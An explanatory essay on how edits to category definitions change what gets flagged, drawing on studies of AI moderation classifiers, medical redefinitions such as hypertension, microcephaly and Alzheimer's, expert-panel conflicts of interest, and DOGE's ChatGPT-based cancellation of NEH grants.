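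The researchers built PolicyShiftGuard-7B from a general model that scored 4.8. Part of its training used pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it, and rewarded the model for rating a violation as more likely under the blocking policy. Without that comparison, its F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Its F1 was 86.8 on the kinds of policies it had trained on and 67.0 on unfamiliar ones, which may well include an operator's next edit.

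### Exceptions and shades of meaning

A rule such as "exclude strikes" gives the model something concrete to look for, but many real edits add an exception that depends on context. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding exceptions and conditions cut GPT-5.5's share of fully correct answers by about a third and Claude Opus 4.7's by nearly half, from 58.1% with independent rules to 30.4%.

Zhang and colleagues found that a common mistake was applying exceptions too readily. A model responded to a phrase that resembled the exception's condition but failed to account for other details that ruled it out, so it could excuse a real violation. For example, an exemption for news reporting might protect abuse that only looks like a news report. More reasoning helps, especially with unfamiliar policies. When GPT-5.5 used its highest reasoning setting instead of a low one, a more lenient score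 rose by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on those with invented vocabulary.

Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs shows how an exemption can seem to work better than it does. After they added one to ShieldGemma's policy, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system they tested. But the lower scores for abusive posts suggest that the model had become more lenient towards every post containing a slur, not better at telling reclaimed uses from abusive ones. Leniency improved its F1 because it had been flagging too many reclaimed uses. The operator could have got much the same result by raising the threshold for flagging.

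Definitions of reclaimed and abusive use had different effects on the general models. Gemma 2's label changes were usually corrections, but Llama 3 and WildChat introduced more errors than they fixed. Labeling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, both with the definitions in their prompts. All these systems are older than the ones in the protest experiment, so the gap may have narrowed.

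Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. They found 14 recurring elements in 20 definitions, such as a list of protected characteristics, a note that hate can be implicit, and an exception for attacks on someone's opinions. They combined many of these elements into new definitions and tested them on three small models. Adding detail reduced missed hate speech in some cases and false positives in others, with no consistent pattern across models.

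By contrast, Mamaev's three models agreed on which protest definitions were broad and which were narrow. The protest definitions differ in things a reader can check, such as crowd size or whether the people are on strike. The hate speech definitions often differ in phrases like "malevolent intentions", which leave more room for interpretation. Differences between the models and the texts may also play a part. Still, an operator who wants an edit to have a predictable effect should state it as a condition that someone could check.

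### When only the wording changes

Rewording an instruction can greatly change how much a model flags, even if the rule stays the same. In Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous. After Hu reworded the instruction, it flagged 49% of them. The same rewording hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate went from 21% to 24%.

Swapping the answer letters, which leaves the definition unchanged, turned one very permissive model into a very strict one. The original prompt told the models to answer A to flag an item and B to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of violations to missing 2% on a test of everyday moral judgments, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

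The order of the rules also affects a model's verdicts. Li and colleagues gave models the same policy with its rules in different orders and found that the consistency of their verdicts averaged between 66% and 89%, depending on the model. DynaGuard's accuracy was 82% with the original order and averaged 74% with the others.

These are small models, and larger ones are probably steadier. But Claude Sonnet 5 still changed 12.0% of its protest labels when the researchers only paraphrased a definition. Some of that is randomness, since repeating the same prompt on a small sample of protest texts changed 5.0% of the labels. On the hate speech texts, paraphrasing changed only 1.4% of its labels.

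### A correct total from wrong labels

An operator who checks an edited system by comparing its total with a sample that people have labelled can be badly misled. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label 500 tweets, 43.0% of which were hateful. One model, Zephyr, also labelled exactly 43.0% of them hateful.

The totals matched by coincidence, because Zephyr made the same number of errors in each direction. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets (31.6%) and wrongly labelled 68 of the other 285 as hateful (23.9%). Nearly a third of the tweets it called hateful were not hateful.

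They cancel only at that particular base rate. Suppose the share of hateful tweets fell to 10% and Zephyr's error rates stayed the same. It would catch 68.4% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flag 23.9% of the others, so it would report:

0.10 × 0.684 + 0.90 × 0.239 ≈ 28%

Hate speech would have fallen by more than three quarters, but the chart would show a drop of only about a third. So a system that matched the human total exactly when the operator tested it could still badly mismeasure any later change.

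The prompt's framing also changed the totals. Zephyr's estimate of the share of hate speech fell to 36.6% when Kotte's prompt described it as a labelling function and not a helpful assistant, and rose to 47.0% when he let it reason first. With the original prompt, Mistral's estimate was 75.2% and Qwen2.5's was 70.6%. An operator that switched from Zephyr to Mistral would see its estimate nearly double even if the content stayed the same. To avoid being misled, the operator would need to check missed cases and false alarms separately before and after any change to the model or prompt.

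### Which edits reach the flags

An edit to a definition is most likely to take full effect when it adds or removes a concrete condition, the text being classified contains the information needed to check that condition, and a capable general model applies the definition. The nurses' picket is the clearest example. Such edits are a problem for oversight because an operator could remove a whole class of cases with one sentence, and the system would apply the change at once. Outsiders would therefore need to know about the change when it happens.

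Edits that depend on context, such as an exemption for reclaimed slurs, often have only a partial effect. Deleting a rule can also have only a partial effect, especially in a specialised safety model. In these cases, neither the old definition nor the new one accurately describes what the system does. Running the system with each definition and counting the flags would still measure the change correctly, but readers could misinterpret the result. If a model keeps enforcing a deleted rule, the flag count will hardly change, and the rule will seem to have been unimportant.

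Editing the definition has no effect on a trained classifier until someone retrains it, and almost no effect on a model that keeps to a fixed list of harms. An operator facing complaints could therefore publish a new exemption while its system kept flagging the same posts. The operator might not realise this, since a policy team can rewrite the text without knowing how the classifier works. To find out which definition is in force, reviewers would need to see decisions on test cases as well as the published policy.

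Flags can also change while the definition stays the same, if someone rewords the prompt, reorders the policy or groups the items differently. A log that records only changes to the definition would omit these other changes, and keeping an old definition wouldn't prevent them.

Before releasing an edit, an operator can test whether the model applies it by running the old text, the new text and a paraphrase of the old text on the same sample, and having people check some of the items whose labels change. The sample should also include pairs of items that differ only in the edited condition, such as a picket by striking nurses and a rally by nurses who are not on strike. If the new text changes the labels no more than the paraphrase does, and the model gives both items in each pair the same label, it is probably not applying the edit.

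## When a boundary widens, are the added cases real?

An operator that knows its model applies a wider definition still has to decide whether the extra flags are worth having. Critics of widening expect most of them to be false positives, as Frances did when psychiatrists proposed milder disorders for DSM-5. Defenders expect real cases that the old rule missed. Doctors have had this argument about many diseases, and can often follow the people a wider definition adds for years to see what happens to them.

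### Why a small shift adds so many people

Many medical definitions are cutoffs on a continuous scale. Systolic blood pressure, the first of the two numbers in a reading, is the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Suppose it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 18. To find the share of people above a cutoff, subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution:

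cutoff of 140: (140 − 125) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.83, so about 20% of people are above it

cutoff of 130: (130 − 125) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.28, so about 39% of people are above it

Lowering the cutoff from 140 to 130 mm Hg nearly doubles the number of people classified as having high blood pressure. Lowering it from 170 to 160 would add only about 2% of the population, because fewer people have readings in that range. Each mm Hg around 165 covers about 0.19% of the population, compared with 1.9% around 135. Widening a definition usually moves the cutoff from the tail of the distribution towards the middle, where more people are, so each step tends to add more people than the last. The people added are also the mildest cases in the category.

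### High blood pressure in 2017

In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the US cutoff for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. (The second number is diastolic pressure, the pressure between heartbeats.) In a national survey from 2011 to 2014, 31.9% of adults had hypertension by the old definition and 45.6% by the new one. The rise is smaller than in the illustration partly because both figures include people already taking drugs for high blood pressure.

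The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. (The first figure is above 31.9% because the old guideline also recommended drugs for some people below its main cutoff.) Most of the added people therefore got a diagnosis and lifestyle advice, but no prescription.

The same edit had a bigger effect in Nepal. *Estimated Change in Prevalence of Hypertension in Nepal* reports that the edit raised the share of surveyed adults classified as hypertensive from 21.2% to 44.2%. The median diastolic pressure in the survey was 77, so the new cutoff of 80 fell where readings were most concentrated. An operator that copies another platform's threshold could also see an unexpectedly large rise in flags if many of its own cases score near that threshold.

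Critics objected at once. Bell, Doust and Glasziou (2018) report in *Incremental benefits and harms* that a committee of the American College of Physicians called the changes "not supported by evidence", and that the family doctors' academy complained that nobody had assessed the harms of treating people to a lower pressure. They also write that medical panels widen definitions more often than they narrow them, and that a wider definition usually labels people as unwell even if their risk is low.

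The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) recommends drugs even for low-risk adults if three to six months of lifestyle changes don't bring their blood pressure below 130/80. The cutoff for diagnosis stayed the same, but for millions of people a diagnosis could now lead to a prescription.

### Judging the added group separately

Sayed, Peterson and Navar (2026), in *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines*, estimated that 33.0 million American adults not taking blood pressure drugs qualified for them under both the 2017 and 2025 guidelines. Another 18.8 million could newly qualify under the 2025 guidelines if lifestyle changes failed. The newly qualifying group had an average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 2.4%, compared with 9.2% for those who qualified under both.

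The best evidence on whether treatment helps comes from Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, who pooled data on 344,716 people in 48 randomised trials. Lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut strokes, heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events by about 10%, and they found no reliable sign that this relative benefit depended on a person's starting pressure. That seems to support the wider definition, but a tenth of a small risk is a small benefit:

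people to treat to prevent one event = 1 ÷ (risk × 0.10)

The table shows this formula's results for both groups, assuming that everyone takes the drugs for ten years and that their blood pressure falls by 5 mm Hg.

| | Qualified under both guidelines | Newly qualified | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 33.0 million | 18.8 million | 51.8 million |
| Average ten-year risk | 9.2% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
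| People treated per event prevented | about 110 | about 420 | about 150 |
| Events prevented | 304,000 | 45,000 | 349,000 |

Judging the change requires looking at the added group alone, because the others would have qualified anyway. Widening the rule increases the number of people treated by 57% but the number of events prevented by only 15%. The last column alone can make the wider rule seem nearly as good as the old one, with 150 people treated to prevent one event instead of 110, because the old group provides most of the benefit.

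Even the figure of 420 may be optimistic. Rahimi, Nazarzadeh and Rodgers (2025), in *Advancing Risk-Based Approaches in Blood Pressure Management*, note that even the lowest-risk people in the trials behind the recommendation had a ten-year risk of about 10%. No trial has directly tested whether the drugs prevent events in people at much lower risk. Adler and colleagues didn't study harms. Among low-risk patients with mild hypertension by the older definition, observational data link treatment to one extra case of fainting for every 35 people treated over ten years, and one of acute kidney injury for every 91. Fainting is usually much less serious than a stroke, but it is also much more common than the benefit.

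Rahimi and colleagues assume that each 5 mm Hg fall in blood pressure multiplies the risk by 0.90. Stronger treatment that achieved a 15 mm Hg fall would therefore multiply the risk by 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73. Doctors would then need to treat about 150 people in the newly qualified group to prevent one event, though this would probably cause more side effects.

Defenders of the wider definition have a better argument when risk is measured over a longer period. The newly qualified people are 45 years old on average, compared with 57 in the other group, so ten years is a short period for them. Their risk over ten years is a quarter of the other group's, but over 30 years Sayed and colleagues put it at 14.4%, half the other group's 28.8%. In *Call to action*, the British and Irish Hypertension Society questions whether it is ethical to withhold cheap drugs until the damage is irreversible.

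Some people outside the category may also be better candidates for treatment. The adults who qualified under neither guideline had an average ten-year risk of 3.4%, higher than that of the newly qualified group, because they include some older people and people with diabetes whose blood pressure is below the cutoff. If the drugs reduce risk by the same proportion at any starting pressure, many of these people would benefit more than those the guideline added. Adler and colleagues therefore want doctors to choose patients by overall risk, and relying on blood pressure to choose them may be a bigger problem than where the cutoff is set.

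People who know all these figures can still disagree about whether it is worth treating 420 people to prevent one event, but they would at least be discussing the correct group of 18.8 million people.

### The Will Rogers effect

Comparing the averages before and after a change can mislead in another way. Suppose six people will live another 2, 4, 6, 8, 22 and 24 years. Doctors initially consider only the first two ill, then widen the definition to include the next two.

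| | Ill | Average | Healthy | Average | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 2, 4 | 3 | 6, 8, 22, 24 | 15 | 11 |
| New definition | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 22, 24 | 23 | 11 |

Both groups now live longer on average, although no one's lifespan has changed. Moving the two borderline people raised both averages because they were the sickest in the healthy group but are fitter than everyone else in the ill group. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

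*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) found the effect in real patients by comparing people first treated for lung cancer in 1977 with people treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had higher six-month survival in each of the three main stages of the disease. But new kinds of scans had moved some of them from an early stage to a later one by revealing spreading cancer that doctors would previously have missed. When the researchers grouped patients by their symptoms, which a scan can't change, survival in the two periods was similar.

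Survival had also risen among the later patients as a whole. Moving people between groups can't cause that, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers found that the later patients' survival was measured from a more favourable point in the illness, so they would have seemed to survive longer even with the same treatment. An overall average is therefore a good check against the Will Rogers effect, but only if survival is measured from the same point in the illness as before.

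The problem still occurs. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* discusses a standard that judges lung cancer surgery by how thoroughly surgeons examine lymph nodes. A more thorough search moves patients with hidden cancer in their nodes into a later stage, so survival rates rise in both stages even if the search helps nobody. Hospitals could then cite the higher rates as proof that the standard works.

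A platform could make the same mistake with hate speech. If it widened the category to include posts that are merely rude, the average flagged post would become milder and the average unflagged post would become more polite. A manager could report both as progress, even though what users wrote had not changed.

### Suspected microcephaly in Brazil

In late 2015, doctors in Brazil were seeing clusters of babies with microcephaly, an unusually small head that often comes with brain damage, in areas where the Zika virus was spreading. The health ministry wanted to find every case. According to *Congenital brain abnormalities during a Zika virus epidemic in Salvador, Brazil*, it required hospitals from November 17 to report every full-term baby with a head circumference of 33 cm or less. It lowered the cutoff to 32 cm in December and adopted World Health Organization growth standards in March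 2016.

The first cutoff would have included about a fifth of healthy babies. *Microcephaly in Brazil* (Victora, Schuler-Faccini and colleagues, 2016) estimated how several rules would perform in a country with almost 2.9 million births a year. The last two columns of the table add an assumption of 1,000 real cases a year. The two rules based on standard deviations (SD) compare each baby with healthy babies of the same sex born after the same number of weeks of pregnancy.

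| Rule for a suspected case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Suspected cases a year | Real cases found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 cm or less | 92% | 79.3% | 602,000 | 920 | 0.15% |
| 32 cm or less | 86% | 93.8% | 178,000 | 860 | 0.5% |
| More than 2 SD below average | 85% | 97.8% | 63,000 | 850 | 1.3% |
| More than 3 SD below average | 57% | 99.9% | 3,000 | 570 | 19% |

Microcephaly is so rare that even with a specificity of 93.8%, almost all positives are false. The share of real cases is even lower among the 424,000 babies with a head circumference between 32 and 33 cm, of whom about 60, or one in 7,000, have the condition. To find each one, doctors would have to examine about 7,000 babies, perhaps with brain scans that deliver about 100 times the radiation of a chest X-ray, while the parents waited for results.

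Hospitals couldn't keep up even with the cases they did report. By January 30, 2016, they had reported 4,783 suspected cases since mid-2015, and 3,670 were still under investigation. Doctors had confirmed 404, a little over a third of those they had finished examining. Victora and colleagues warn that babies with visible deformities were probably examined first, which may explain why this share is far higher than the precision in the table.

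Hospitals also seem to have reported only a small share of the babies who met the rule. At the estimated rates, the two cutoffs should have produced about 65,000 reports between November 17 and January 30. Doctors were probably applying a narrower definition of their own, which spared many families a report but made the official count hard to interpret. *Population-based surveillance for congenital zika virus syndrome* later found similar results. It followed 11,850 suspected cases from 2015 to 2018 through a complete investigation, and 28.3% were confirmed or probable.

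The wide definition was reasonable because nobody knew much about the new epidemic, and the babies with the mildest cases might have gained the most from early help. But doctors had no effective treatment for microcephaly, and they could still find missed cases later in infancy. Victora and colleagues recommended the 2 SD rule, which finds almost as many real cases as the 32 cm rule with about a third as many suspected cases. Two of them had helped to create the growth standards it uses, though they didn't profit from them. Their sensitivity figures are rough because they come from only 31 babies, but the rule has the obvious advantage of accounting for the length of the pregnancy, so it doesn't flag a baby just for arriving a few weeks early. Adding relevant information can remove false positives that moving a cutoff would remove only by missing more real cases.

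A fixed cutoff also works poorly when applied to a different population. *High Background Congenital Microcephaly in Rural Guatemala* applied competing definitions to the same newborns. Brazil's first rule flagged 125 of them (42%), its second rule flagged 48, and the strictest definition flagged one.

### Alzheimer's disease without symptoms

A brain scan could usually settle whether a suspected case of microcephaly was real, but experts disagree about what a real case of Alzheimer's disease is. In 2024, a work group sponsored by the Alzheimer's Association published new criteria that define the disease by biological changes in the brain, which appear before any symptoms (Jack, 2025, *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease*). One such change is a build-up of the protein amyloid, which doctors can detect with a scan. Under this definition, a person with a normal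 memory can have Alzheimer's disease.

The International Working Group, a rival group of researchers, replied the same year in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024), proposing a definition that requires both symptoms and positive markers. *From clinical judgment to biology* explains that the group would describe people with positive markers and normal cognition only as "at risk". According to MDedge, the group's literature review found that most such people will never develop symptoms.

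*Biological Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease Based on Amyloid Status* reports that of 1,000 women aged 65 who have amyloid in the brain but no symptoms, about 293 will develop Alzheimer's dementia in their lifetime, compared with about 187 of 1,000 women the same age without amyloid. For a woman of 90 with amyloid, the risk is only 8.4%, largely because she is likely to die of something else first. If the diagnosis is meant to identify people who will develop dementia, about 70% of the 65-year-old women with amyloid are false positives.

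Supporters of the biological definition wouldn't accept that count. They think the women who die without symptoms had the disease at an early stage, much as someone can die with a small cancer that never caused trouble. They also expect treatment to work best before much damage has occurred, and regulators have approved drugs that target the underlying changes. Risk figures can't show whether early treatment prevents dementia, so that would have to be tested in trials of people without symptoms. If the trials showed that it does, the wider category would be much more useful.

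Later work suggests that the yes-or-no label hides large differences in risk. HealthDay's *MCI Dementia Risks Up With Increasing Biological Severity of Alzheimer Disease* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic study by Jack and colleagues of 5,158 people without cognitive impairment, whose risk of later impairment rose with the amount of amyloid in their brains. According to Particle.news' *Mayo Clinic Model Estimates 10-Year and Lifetime Risk of Cognitive Decline*, the estimated lifetime risk passed 80% for some 75-year-old women who had both high amyloid and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 29.3% above, because it includes mild cognitive impairment, which is more common than dementia. A doctor who can tell patients their individual risks may not need to decide which of them have the disease.

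Requiring a second marker could also narrow the category. *Tau PET positivity* analysed scans for tau, another protein involved in Alzheimer's, from 42 groups of participants worldwide. Among people with amyloid but no cognitive impairment, 17.4% had a positive tau scan at age 60 and 22.2% at age 80. Requiring both amyloid and a positive tau scan would therefore exclude about four fifths of them.

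*Lifetime risk and projected burden of dementia* (2025) puts the chance of developing some form of dementia after age 55 at 42%. At that rate, many people with a positive marker would develop dementia even if the marker did not predict it, so supporters of a marker have to show that people without it develop dementia less often.

The committees that write the criteria have rarely checked such results before moving the boundary again. *Changing definitions of disease* (Van der Molen, Boenink and colleagues, 2025) compared ten versions of the criteria from 1984 to 2024. Most revisions made the criteria easier to meet, and the documents hardly discussed how earlier versions had affected patients or research.

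### Applying this to AI flags

An operator can avoid that omission cheaply. Before it widens a definition, it can count both ways and have people judge a random sample of the items that only the new version flags. If it knows only the totals, it can still work out the precision of the added flags, as long as the new rule keeps all the old ones:

added precision = (new flags × new precision − old flags × old precision) ÷ (new flags − old flags)

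Precision here has to mean the share of flags that fit the category's purpose, judged by the same standard for the old and new rules. Suppose the old rule produced 10,000 flags, of which 80% fit, and the new one produces 15,000, of which 60% fit. The number that fit rises from 8,000 to 9,000, so only 1,000 of the 5,000 added flags, or 20%, fit. A platform might accept that if a flag only sends a post to a reviewer, but not if it suspends the account.

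Doctors can check a wider definition of a condition by waiting to see whether patients have a stroke, for example, and both critics and defenders of the definition will accept the result. Operators of AI systems usually have no such outcome to check. Fraud is sometimes an exception, because a customer may dispute the payment. But no later event shows whether a post was hateful. Later violence is a poor test of an "extremist" flag, because most people who share extremist material never commit violence, and an agency may have other reasons to look for the material.

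Without an outcome to check, an operator has to rely on human judgment. Reviewers shouldn't simply apply the new definition, because that can't reveal its flaws. They could instead answer a question the operator wrote before the change, such as whether a post attacks people for belonging to a group, without knowing which version of the definition flagged it. Their answers will still differ, as the labels for reclaimed slurs did. Members of the targeted group may also recognize attacks that other reviewers miss, or jokes that others misread, so the choice of reviewers can affect whether the added cases look real.

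Acting on a flag can also remove the evidence of whether it was correct. If a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the customer would have disputed it. Medical researchers handle this problem by choosing at random who receives a treatment, and a bank could similarly let through a random sample of small payments that only the new rule flags. A platform could leave up some of the newly flagged posts and count how many users report them, but user reports are weaker evidence because people also report posts they merely disagree with.

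## Do interested parties move boundaries in their own favour?

People who decide where a boundary belongs often stand to gain from where they put it. An *interested party* is anyone who gains or loses by how many cases a category contains. A drug company gains customers when a panel widens the definition of a disease, and an insurer may save money when a panel narrows it. Most operators of AI systems are interested parties too, since a platform is held responsible for its hate speech figures and a bank has to pay for some of its customers' fraud losses. If interested parties regularly move boundaries in their own favour, letting operators write their own definitions is riskier.

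### Expert panels with industry ties

The best systematic evidence comes from medicine. In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) looked for the most recent decisions by expert panels on how to define common diseases in the United States. They found 16 publications on 14 conditions. Ten proposed widening a definition, one proposed narrowing one, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels lowered a threshold. Others created a category for people who weren't ill yet, such as "pre-hypertension", or adopted a test that finds the disease earlier.

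Fourteen of the 15 panels behind these publications published a section on their members' interests. On average, 75% of members had ties to companies that make drugs, devices or tests, and people with ties chaired 12 of the panels. Members with ties typically had them to seven companies, as consultants, paid speakers or recipients of research money. Of the companies with the most ties to a panel, most sold or were developing a drug for the disease that panel was defining. GSK, which sells asthma drugs, had ties to 20 of the 24 members of a 2009 asthma panel. Six panels briefly mentioned possible harms of their changes, but none assessed them rigorously.

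Moynihan and colleagues say their data can't show even an association between panels' financial ties and widened definitions, let alone that the ties caused the widening, because they had no comparison group. They would have needed similar panels with few ties, to see whether those widened definitions less often.

Their figures allow a rough comparison. Eight of the panels that widened a definition reported what share of their members had ties, and the average was 72%. The average was 75% for the five panels that narrowed a definition or had an unclear effect, although one of these, on diabetes, reported no ties at all. Thirteen panels are far too few to settle the question, but among them, the panels that widened definitions didn't have a higher average share of members with ties. The table shows some of the panels that widened definitions, with the reasons they gave.

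| Condition and year | Effect on the definition | Members with ties | Panel's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, 2003 | Wider | 82% | People just below the cutoff risk later complications |
| Depression, 2012 | Wider | 67% | The exception for bereavement wasn't justified |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 2012 | Wider | 56% | The old age limit was invalid and hindered adult diagnosis |
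| Rheumatoid arthritis, 2010 | Wider | 49% | Earlier treatment and more consistent research |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 2011 | Unclear | 100% | The old system was inadequate, and the new one is simpler |
| Anemia in kidney disease, 2012 | Narrower | 88% | Agreement with the World Health Organization |
| Type 2 diabetes, 2009 | Unclear | 0% | A better test |

The anemia panel is the clearest counterexample. Thirteen of the panel's 17 members had ties to Amgen, which makes a drug for anemia, yet the panel narrowed the definition and so reduced the number of potential customers.

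Two of the panels were work groups for DSM-5. The mood disorders group, which proposed dropping the bereavement exclusion, had 12 members. Eight had industry ties, including five with ties to Pfizer and five with ties to Eli Lilly, which both sold drugs for depression. In the ADHD group, five of the nine members had ties, but the chair had none. That group raised the age by which symptoms must have begun, and expected only a "negligible" rise in diagnoses. Moynihan and colleagues add that other studies of DSM work groups also found ties among most members.

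A count of ties doesn't measure how much money was involved, so a member who gave one paid talk counts the same as one with a large research grant. The study could include only the ties that members chose to disclose.

Financial ties between panel members and companies would be common even if the money changed nobody's mind, because companies and the organisations that set up panels both recruit prominent specialists. A company that sells a treatment probably prefers specialists who already believe in treating early, so the opinion may come before the fee. If Frances is right that experts worry mostly about missed cases, they would lean towards wider definitions even if no company paid them. An earlier study of US drug advisory committees, which Moynihan and colleagues cite, found no significant correlation between members' financial conflicts and how the committees voted.

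In 2009 and 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, recommended that panels generally exclude people with conflicts of interest. If panels had followed the advice, researchers might have had a better test, because they could have checked whether panels widened definitions less often afterwards. But the average share of members with ties was 74% on the earlier panels and 76% on the 2012 panels. Six of the ten earlier publications widened a definition, as did four of the six from 2012.

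### The humanities grants

A lawsuit can provide much more direct evidence of motive, because lawyers can demand emails and question people under oath. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. Scholarly associations and writers sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling in the case, describes in detail how officials chose which grants to cancel.

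In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI and related subjects.

On March 12 two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created, and neither had any experience with grants or the humanities. Their team's mission included "terminat[ing] grants", according to the plaintiffs' court filing, the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026). They therefore had a reason to want a large DEI category, because they could cancel any grant they placed in it.

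Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into lists that he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted under oath that these labels were subjective. He ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual", according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

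Fox then pasted each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and give a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI for the model, and he testified that he didn't know how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

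The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, says Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions (ACLS, 2026). That matches the spreadsheet rows the judge cites, which run from 2 to 1163. The table compares this number with the others in the case.

| Grants | Number |
|---|---|
| On Cavanaugh's first list of grants from the Biden years | 1,295 |
| Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
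| Identified as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone, according to the judge | 1,057 |
| On the final lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Spared, among grants from the Biden years | about 40 |

Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, attributes all 1,057 flags to ChatGPT, which would mean it flagged 91% of the descriptions. But the judge gives the 1,057 figure after describing both the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers, so it may include grants that the staff had flagged.

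The museum in Rogelberg's title is the High Point Museum in North Carolina, which was replacing its old heating and cooling system to protect its collections. ChatGPT answered yes, saying that better preservation fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". The museum had already started the work when DOGE cancelled the grant, and it recovered about 70% of the money.

Eleven of the descriptions concerned heating and cooling equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them. One of the two was for a museum in Vermont that wanted to improve its building because of climate change. Eleven descriptions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true rate for such grants could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to about 50%. But the result does show that ChatGPT did not flag every description.

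### A check that worked in one direction

Accounts differ on what happened to the staff's ratings. TribLive reported that the DOGE team made its own evaluations instead of using the staff's. McMahon found that Fox combined the two and used ChatGPT to recheck grants the staff had marked "not applicable". If the staff had flagged a grant, Fox simply listed it as DEI, according to ACLS. So he rechecked only the grants the staff had not flagged, and he treated the flagged ones alike even though the staff had distinguished between high, medium and low.

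Under this procedure, a grant escaped the DEI label only if both the staff and ChatGPT cleared it. If their errors are independent, the specificity of the whole process is the product of the two:

combined specificity = staff's specificity × ChatGPT's specificity

Suppose each of them correctly clears 80% of the grants that have nothing to do with DEI. Together they clear only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so more than a third of the unrelated grants get the label. If Fox had required both to apply the label, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the unrelated grants would have received it, but he would also have missed more grants that did promote DEI. A second review can make a process stricter or more lenient, depending on which answers it can overturn.

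The staff's ratings weren't neutral either. NEH employees had helped choose many of these grants, and their agency's future was at stake, so they had reasons to minimize the number they rated as DEI. The number of staff ratings that ChatGPT reversed doesn't by itself show whether ChatGPT or the staff was right.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, tried to correct some of the results. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that any project should continue if the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written those reasons. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The cancellation letters went out under McDonald's name the same week. The version the judge reproduces doesn't mention DEI, so a museum director who received it wouldn't have known there was a classification to dispute.

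### What the prompt left open

The executive order required agencies to find grantees who received money to "provide or advance" DEI programs. Fox instead asked ChatGPT whether a project related to DEI "at all". ChatGPT flagged a history of the persecution of Uyghurs in China, which concerns the treatment of a minority but doesn't provide or advance a diversity program. By changing the verb, Fox widened the category well beyond the order he was supposed to be carrying out, but the column in his spreadsheet was still called "DEI".

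With a threshold this low, most of the flags could be wrong under a stricter rule even if the model applied the threshold correctly. Suppose the stricter rule counted only projects that actually advanced DEI, and a third of the 1,162 projects, or about 387, did. If ChatGPT flagged 1,057 projects, at most 387 of those flags, or 37%, could be right under that rule.

Congress created the NEH to support the study of history, culture and religion, subjects that come up constantly in discussions of diversity. Without a definition of DEI, the model had to rely on its own interpretation of the term, and it could find a connection in almost any project. It flagged a project to recover ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses on the grounds that the writings offered insight into Jewish thought. It also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany for celebrating the culture of the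 period, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra for sharing "valuable cultural heritage".

There was no definition of DEI, so nobody can say for certain whether these were false positives. A whaling museum, for example, had promised an "inclusive" exhibition, and flagging it was correct if DEI means any mention of inclusion. McDonald had no written rule to hold Fox to, so he could only object that the reasons made no sense to him.

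The answer format added to the problem. A language model writes from left to right, so unless it reasoned first, it had to choose "Yes" or "No" before it wrote the explanation. The explanations may therefore have been written to justify a verdict it had already given. Unlike the models in the protest experiment, it also couldn't answer that a description was too short to tell.

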